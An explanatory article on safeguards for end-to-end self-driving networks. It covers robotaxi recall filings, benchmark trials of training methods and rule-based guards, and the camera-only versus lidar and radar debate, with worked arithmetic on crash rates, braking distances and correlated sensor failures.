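Cruise estimated that, without the update, its cars would have had a collision like the one in San Francisco about once every 10 to 100 million miles, according to Fox Business' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash*. Suppose human drivers have 20 serious crashes in 100 million miles, and a robotaxi fleet avoids the 18 caused by speeding, drunk driving or phone use. If the fleet adds one strange crash of its own, it has three, 85% fewer than the human drivers.

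That one crash may still involve an error no attentive person would make. Exponent accepted that an alert driver would have known that something had hit the car and would have checked before driving on. At the other end of Cruise's range, the fleet would add ten strange crashes, for a total of 12, only 40% fewer than the human drivers. A company may need to drive tens of millions of miles to find out which end of the range is more accurate.

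The average also doesn't measure the perception network alone. A fleet may have few crashes because its network misses very little, or because its cars drive slowly, keep their distance, avoid difficult roads and get help from remote staff. The recall filings are more specific, but Waymo mentions a failure to detect or recognise something in only two of its six, and in both it gives a faulty response as an alternative or additional cause. In the other four, it blames prediction, the damage score together with the map, a rule about priority vehicles, or the decision to keep driving.

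These systems are end-to-end to very different degrees. Koopman's account of the Cruise car describes separate tracking, prediction and collision-checking functions, which fits a modular pipeline with learned parts. Waymo describes its current system as a hybrid that it trains end to end, but its filings don't specify which of the faulty functions were learned or trained together. By Tesla's own account, its taxis come closest to a single end-to-end network, but they have driven far fewer driverless miles than Waymo's. A crash report that mentions a fence or a pothole also doesn't include what the network detected before the car reached it.

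## Trials of safeguards against disastrous errors

Engineers can try to prevent disastrous errors by training a network differently or by checking its output before the car acts on it. Several studies from 2026 tested one or both methods and counted the severe failures that remained.

### Fewer zero scores

DiffusionDrive is an end-to-end network that plans a four-second path from camera and lidar data. It starts with a few typical paths, adds random noise and refines the result in two steps. Sural and Rajkumar (2026), in *DriveSafer*, tried to reduce its worst failures rather than raise its average score. They used NAVSIM, the benchmark of recorded drives behind the PDMS score. In simplified form,

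PDMS = no collision × on the road × average of the other marks

where the other marks cover progress, comfort and time to collision. A path that earns 90 out of 100 for those still scores zero if it leaves the road. Sural and Rajkumar say that a plan also scores zero if it goes the wrong way, such as straight on after an instruction to turn right. The average can hide these failures. DiffusionDrive averaged 88.1, although 653 of its 12,146 plans scored zero.

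DriveSafer changes both the network's training and the choice of path. In training, it adds to the loss when a planned point lies off the road, comes too close to another road user or makes the motion jerky. The extra loss for closeness is max(0, m − d), where d is the distance to the other road user and m is a minimum distance. If m is 2 metres, a point 1.5 metres from a cyclist adds 0.5, and a point 3 metres away adds nothing.

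When the car is driving, DriveSafer makes small variations of the network's preferred path, changing its heading and speed by 5% or shifting it sideways by less than a metre. It adds the network's second and third choices, checks every candidate against a map and the predicted positions of other road users, and picks the safest.

The number of plans scoring zero fell by 48%, from 653 to 340. Most of this reduction came from keeping the car on the road, as the number of plans that left it fell from 448 to 154. Leaving the road always gives a score of zero, so subtracting these plans leaves 205 that failed for other reasons before and 186 after. The collision-avoidance score rose only from 98.2 to 98.3.

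The map probably explains much of this pattern. NAVSIM uses a map to judge whether a path leaves the road, and DriveSafer can consult a map when it chooses the path. On a real street, roadworks may have moved the lanes, and the car has to know its position to within a fraction of a lane. The collision check relies on the network's own detections, so if the network misses a pedestrian, a path through that pedestrian scores as well as any other.

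Sural and Rajkumar don't report separate results for the training and the path selection, and they leave tests on a real car for later. On the benchmark, one plan in 36 still scored zero.

### Training on paths to avoid

Recordings show a network what a good driver did, but not which similar paths would have hit something. In *Reinforcing End-to-End Autonomous Driving Safety via Negative-Aware Planning*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected such paths by searching a library of about 16,000 for each training scene. They looked for paths that stayed within an average of 0.3 to 1 metre of the human driver's path but scored zero on the benchmark, and found at least one for 85.8% of the training examples.

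Their network, NegWAM, predicts future video frames as well as the car's path. An extra loss pushes its path away from each unsafe one:

loss = max(0, 0.9a − d)

Here a is the distance between the unsafe path and the human's, and d is the distance between the unsafe path and the network's. If a is 0.8 metres and d is 0.5, the loss is 0.22. If the network copies the human exactly, d is also 0.8 and the loss is zero, so the new term doesn't conflict with imitation. A second term trains the network to rank the human's path above the unsafe ones in a given scene. The ranking depends on the scene because a path that is safe beside a parked car may be dangerous when someone opens the door.

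On navhard, a set of difficult NAVSIM scenes with computer-generated follow-ups, the overall score rose from 37.7 to 40.4. Extra training without the unsafe paths gave 38.2, so the paths account for about 2.2 points of the gain. As with DriveSafer, the gain came from staying on the road. The score for this rose from 88.7 to 94.4 on the original scenes. The score for avoiding at-fault collisions went from 96.8 to 96.6. The benchmark has no separate scenes for tuning, and the other settings the team tried gave between 39.0 and 39.8, so 40.4 may be slightly too high.

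Zhang and colleagues also ran the network in HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator. The overall score rose from 27.2 to 30.6, but the whole gain came from easy scenarios. In the hard ones the score fell from 16.1 to 14.2, and in the extreme ones from 12.6 to 10.8. This is a poor result for a safeguard, which a car needs most in hard scenarios. The network also took 0.88 seconds to produce each plan, during which a car at 50 km/h covers 12 metres.

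*Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) proposes generating whole dangerous scenes for training. A program searches for movements of another vehicle that make one particular planner fail, discards the scenes with no safe escape, and renders the rest as realistic video, with the escape as the correct response for training. The method targets dangerous traffic, so it wouldn't by itself teach a network to handle obstacles such as a sofa in the lane.

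### A guard that can overrule the network

Patiño Idarraga and colleagues left a trained network, TFv6, unchanged and put a rule-based guard between it and the car's controls. The guard works in three steps:

1. It reads four signals that TFv6 already makes available: detected objects with their classes, a map of the scene from above, radar returns and the planned path.
2. It applies five rules, which turn the scene into limits on the command. They cover obstacles in the path, the speed limit, red lights, pedestrians and sharp steering at speed.
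3. It replaces a command that breaks a limit with the nearest permitted one, and passes on any other command unchanged.

For a red light, the guard calculates the highest speed from which the car could still stop in the remaining distance d, then compares it with the current speed v:

v(stop) = √(2ad), limit = (v(stop) − v)/k

The command runs from −1 for full braking to 1 for full throttle, and k sets how strongly the guard reacts. Suppose the stop line is 12 metres away and the car can brake at 6 m/s², so the highest safe speed is 12 m/s. If the car is travelling at 15 m/s and k is 5, the limit is −0.6. The guard would change a light throttle command of 0.3 to −0.6, but leave a braking command of −0.8 unchanged.

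The guard checks for obstacles in a corridor around the planned path. It narrows the corridor when the path steers around something, so that it doesn't block a sensible detour. If the perception system briefly loses a confirmed obstacle, the guard still allows for it, as a precaution against the kind of lost tracking history that contributed to the Tempe crash.

The team tested the guard on Fail2Drive, the simulator benchmark with paired ordinary and changed routes.

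| Measure | TFv6 alone | With the guard |
|---|---|---|
| Success, changed routes | 70.7% | 81.3% |
| Success, ordinary routes | 93.3% | 92.3% |
| Collisions with pedestrians | 6.3% of routes | 3.0% |
| Collisions with fixed objects | 15.0% | 7.7% |
| Collisions with vehicles | 4.7% | 3.3% |
| Driving too slowly | 72.3% | 92.0% |

The 10.6-point gain on changed routes is a relative gain of 15%. Unlike the two training methods, the guard clearly reduced collisions. When the network mistook a painted wall for open road, the radar detected something solid, so the guard stopped the car.

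The guard also caused delays, raising timeouts by 5 to 8 points. On Bench2Drive, it reduced TFv6's success rate from 99.0% of routes to 94.8%. The safety figures rest on small numbers. Over 300 runs, pedestrian collisions would fall from 19 to 9. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues took the results for TFv6 without the guard from a public leaderboard instead of rerunning it, so differences between the two set-ups may account for some of the gain.

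This guard wouldn't work with a network that outputs only steering and braking. Engineers could add the missing outputs, but a car without radar would lack the part of the guard that detected the painted wall. The guard also can't plan a new route. When TFv6 tried to pass an obstacle through the oncoming lane, the guard could only stop the car.

### Detecting occupied space

Occupancy detection lets a car react to a solid object without identifying it. The software divides the space around the car into small cells, and a network estimates whether something fills each one. Lidar can supply the correct answers for training, because an echo shows that something is there even if nobody has labelled it. A mattress on a trolley fills cells just as a van does, so the planner can route the car around it.

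HackerNoon's *Gran Turismo 2026* reports that version 14 of Tesla's FSD builds such a three-dimensional picture from eight cameras. A camera-only network still has to infer the depth of every cell, so a painted wall could lead it to mark the space behind the paint as empty. With lidar, the cells at the wall's surface should show as full, but the planner also has to use them, and the lidar-equipped network in Fail2Drive still hit the wall.

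False alarms limit how sensitive the method can be. A volume 80 metres square and 4 metres high contains 400,000 cells with sides of 40 centimetres. If a network wrongly marks one empty cell in a million as occupied, it produces about four false cells a second at ten frames a second. The system can filter out single cells that appear for only one frame, but that filter might also remove a thin chain across a driveway.

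Nor does a full cell tell the planner how bad a collision would be, so the system still needs something like Waymo's damage score.

### Slowing down, and when stopping is dangerous

A car can also drive more cautiously when its network's confidence is low. *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) tests a filter that tightens its limits as confidence falls, using F1TENTH, a platform for model race cars. In familiar conditions the filter matched the lap times of the most permissive fixed setting, and in unfamiliar ones it matched the safety of the most cautious setting. The paper calls these experiments preliminary. The method also depends on confidence falling when the network is wrong. If the network gives a sofa an 84% probability of being a car, the vehicle may not slow down.

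Large errors in the system's recent predictions are another warning sign. *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (2026) uses them to adjust the safety margin of adaptive cruise control. The controller and filter together took about 2 milliseconds per step on the test computer, adding almost nothing to the stopping distance. In one example the filter resorted to emergency braking, but the paper cautions that this doesn't mean the fallback keeps the car safe.

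That caution is justified. Suppose two cars are travelling along a motorway at 30 m/s, 30 metres apart, and the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react. If the first car brakes at 9 m/s², the second must brake at nearly 13 m/s² to avoid hitting it, which is more than most tyres can manage. If the first car slows at 2 m/s², the second needs only 2.1 m/s². *Argus* (2025), which presents another safeguard for end-to-end systems, cites a pile-up in a tunnel after a Tesla, allegedly in self-driving mode, braked suddenly.

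Whether a stop is safe depends on where the car stops as well as on the braking. A stationary car is in danger on a level crossing, just beyond a blind bend or in the oncoming lane, and it can endanger others by blocking an ambulance. When the rule-based guard stops a car halfway through overtaking, the simulator records a timeout, but on a real road an oncoming lorry might hit the car.

A better fallback is to slow gently and look for somewhere safe to stop, such as a hard shoulder. But finding one depends on the same perception system that the car has just flagged as unreliable, so it may need a simpler backup system with its own sensors.

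If there is a driver, the system can hand over control instead. Sterling Anderson, General Motors' product chief and a former head of Tesla's Autopilot programme, wants GM's planned system to warn the driver well before a handover, according to Playtech's *Fostul șef Tesla Autopilot critică dur strategia lui Elon Musk*. Such early warning should work where a mapped motorway ends, but not for an obstacle such as a sofa 50 metres ahead.

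### Cameras alone or several kinds of sensor

Elon Musk argued in August 2025 that lidar and radar make a car less safe because of "sensor contention". If they disagree with the cameras, he asked, "which one wins?" Electrek's *Elon Musk is lying about Tesla's self-driving* (2025) quotes the post and, as its title suggests, disagrees. TecnoAndroid's *Waymo contro Tesla* reports that Tesla's Elluswamy maintains that cameras alone can provide safe, comfortable and affordable autonomy. Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan* says that cameras are certainly cheaper than lidar, although companies keep their figures secret.

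For a measurement such as distance, neither sensor has to win. A standard method weights each one by its accuracy:

x = (x₁/σ₁² + x₂/σ₂²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

where x₁ and x₂ are the two measurements and σ₁ and σ₂ their typical errors. If a camera puts a lorry at 60 metres with a typical error of 6, and radar puts it at 54 metres with a typical error of 1, the combined estimate is 54.2 metres. Its typical error is slightly below 1 metre, better than either sensor alone, provided that their errors are independent.

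Musk's question is harder to answer when radar indicates a solid object and the camera shows an empty road. The system has to decide whether to brake, and averaging the two readings doesn't settle that. An old radar that cannot distinguish an overhead sign from a stopped vehicle will cause needless stops. Electrek concedes that badly combined sensors add noise, but points out that high-resolution radar, which Musk once said would improve on cameras alone, is now common.

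Waymo's newest system still uses cameras, lidar and radar (Waymo, 2026). Its software chief, Srikanth Thirumalai, described lidar and radar to Fortune (2025) as "an additional safety net". Anderson makes a similar argument for radar and calls the camera-only position almost dogmatic. Both men work for companies that have chosen several kinds of sensor.

Night driving gives some support to the case for lidar. In October 2026, Musk said that the main obstacle to running Tesla's robotaxis later at night was avoiding pets that are hard to see, such as grey kittens on grey asphalt. The Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala (2026) reports that the Austin service had just extended its closing time from 10 to 11 p.m., while Waymo's taxis run all night. In August, Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov had shown footage in which lidar clearly tracked children and dogs on a dark road where the cameras struggled.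 However, Waymo chose that footage, and DonanımHaber's *Elon Musk'tan robotaksi itirafı* notes that a Waymo taxi has run over a cat.

Musk also says that lidar works poorly in snow, rain and dust. Rain does scatter laser light, but Electrek links to a video of a Waymo car driving in heavy rain and notes that Tesla, in its own robotaxi terms, warns of limited service in bad weather.

The closest thing to a trial on real cars came in 2021, when Tesla stopped fitting radar and began switching it off in cars already on the road. InsideEVs' *Elon Musk Overruled Tesla Engineers Who Said Removing Radar Would Be Problematic* relays a Washington Post investigation in which former employees, test drivers and safety officials described more crashes and near misses afterwards. The evidence is their recollections, some of them anonymous, rather than crash rates. Tesla was also changing its camera software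 at the time.

### Two detectors that miss the same objects

The case for several sensors depends on whether they fail together. Suppose two detectors each miss 1 object in 1,000, and the car brakes if either reports something. If their misses are independent, both miss an object with a probability of 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. If a share s of each detector's misses has a cause that defeats both, the probability is about

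s/1,000 + ((1 − s)/1,000)²

The table gives the result for a fleet that meets 10 million objects.

| Share of misses with a common cause | Objects that both detectors miss |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| 1% | 110 |
| 10% | 1,008 |
| 50% | about 5,000 |
| All | 10,000 |

If 1% of each detector's misses have a common cause, the pair misses 11 times as many objects as it would if the detectors failed independently. At 10%, improving each detector on the objects that only it misses would hardly help, because nearly all of the pair's misses come from the common cause.

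A second identical camera helps if one lens breaks, but not in the dark. Lidar works in the dark, but thick fog weakens both lidar and cameras because both depend on light. Radar is less likely to fail with them in fog. If all three sensors feed one network, though, they may all fail to protect against an object that the network was not trained to avoid.

The choice of rule also affects false alarms. If the car brakes when either detector reports an object, it brakes for the false alarms of both. If it brakes only when both detectors report an object, it avoids most false alarms but misses about 2 objects in 1,000, twice as many as with one detector. This trade-off is the strongest part of Musk's argument, because a second sensor prevents collisions only if the car brakes when that sensor alone reports an object.

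Waymo says that more than 200 million miles of driving have made clear that all three sensors are needed, but its post doesn't include a count of the objects that one sensor detected and the others missed. Such a count would be better evidence than comparing Waymo's crashes with Tesla's, because the two fleets also differ in their maps, software and choice of roads.

### The shortage of tests on real cars

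*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* finds that public evidence for the safety of end-to-end systems is mostly benchmark results, with very little formal proof. The trials described here are also benchmark tests. DriveSafer and NegWAM improved plans for recorded scenes, and the rule-based guard ran only in the CARLA simulator. The benchmarks are public, but each team tested its own method. DriveSafer and NegWAM also improve their plans using much the same checks that NAVSIM uses to score them, so some of their gains may reflect a better fit to the score. The safety-weighted detector training and the detector of projected images, both described earlier, also used recordings.

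Waymo's validation layer runs on real roads, but Waymo publishes no comparison with the layer switched off. The layer uses AI, so it could make some of the same errors as the planner. Carrying passengers without the layer could endanger them, but Waymo could simulate the paths the layer rejected and publish how many led to a collision.

Track tests are feasible for common failures. If a safeguard halves a failure rate from 20% to 10%, about 200 runs with it and 200 without would usually be enough to detect the difference. Detecting a fall from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000 would take about 47,000 runs of each kind, so researchers use simulators for rare failures.

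A company can also install a safeguard in ordinary cars without connecting it to the brakes, and record when it would have braked. This would be a cheap way to measure needless braking over millions of miles. It would reveal less about prevented crashes, because the recordings can't show how the driver behind would have reacted to the braking.
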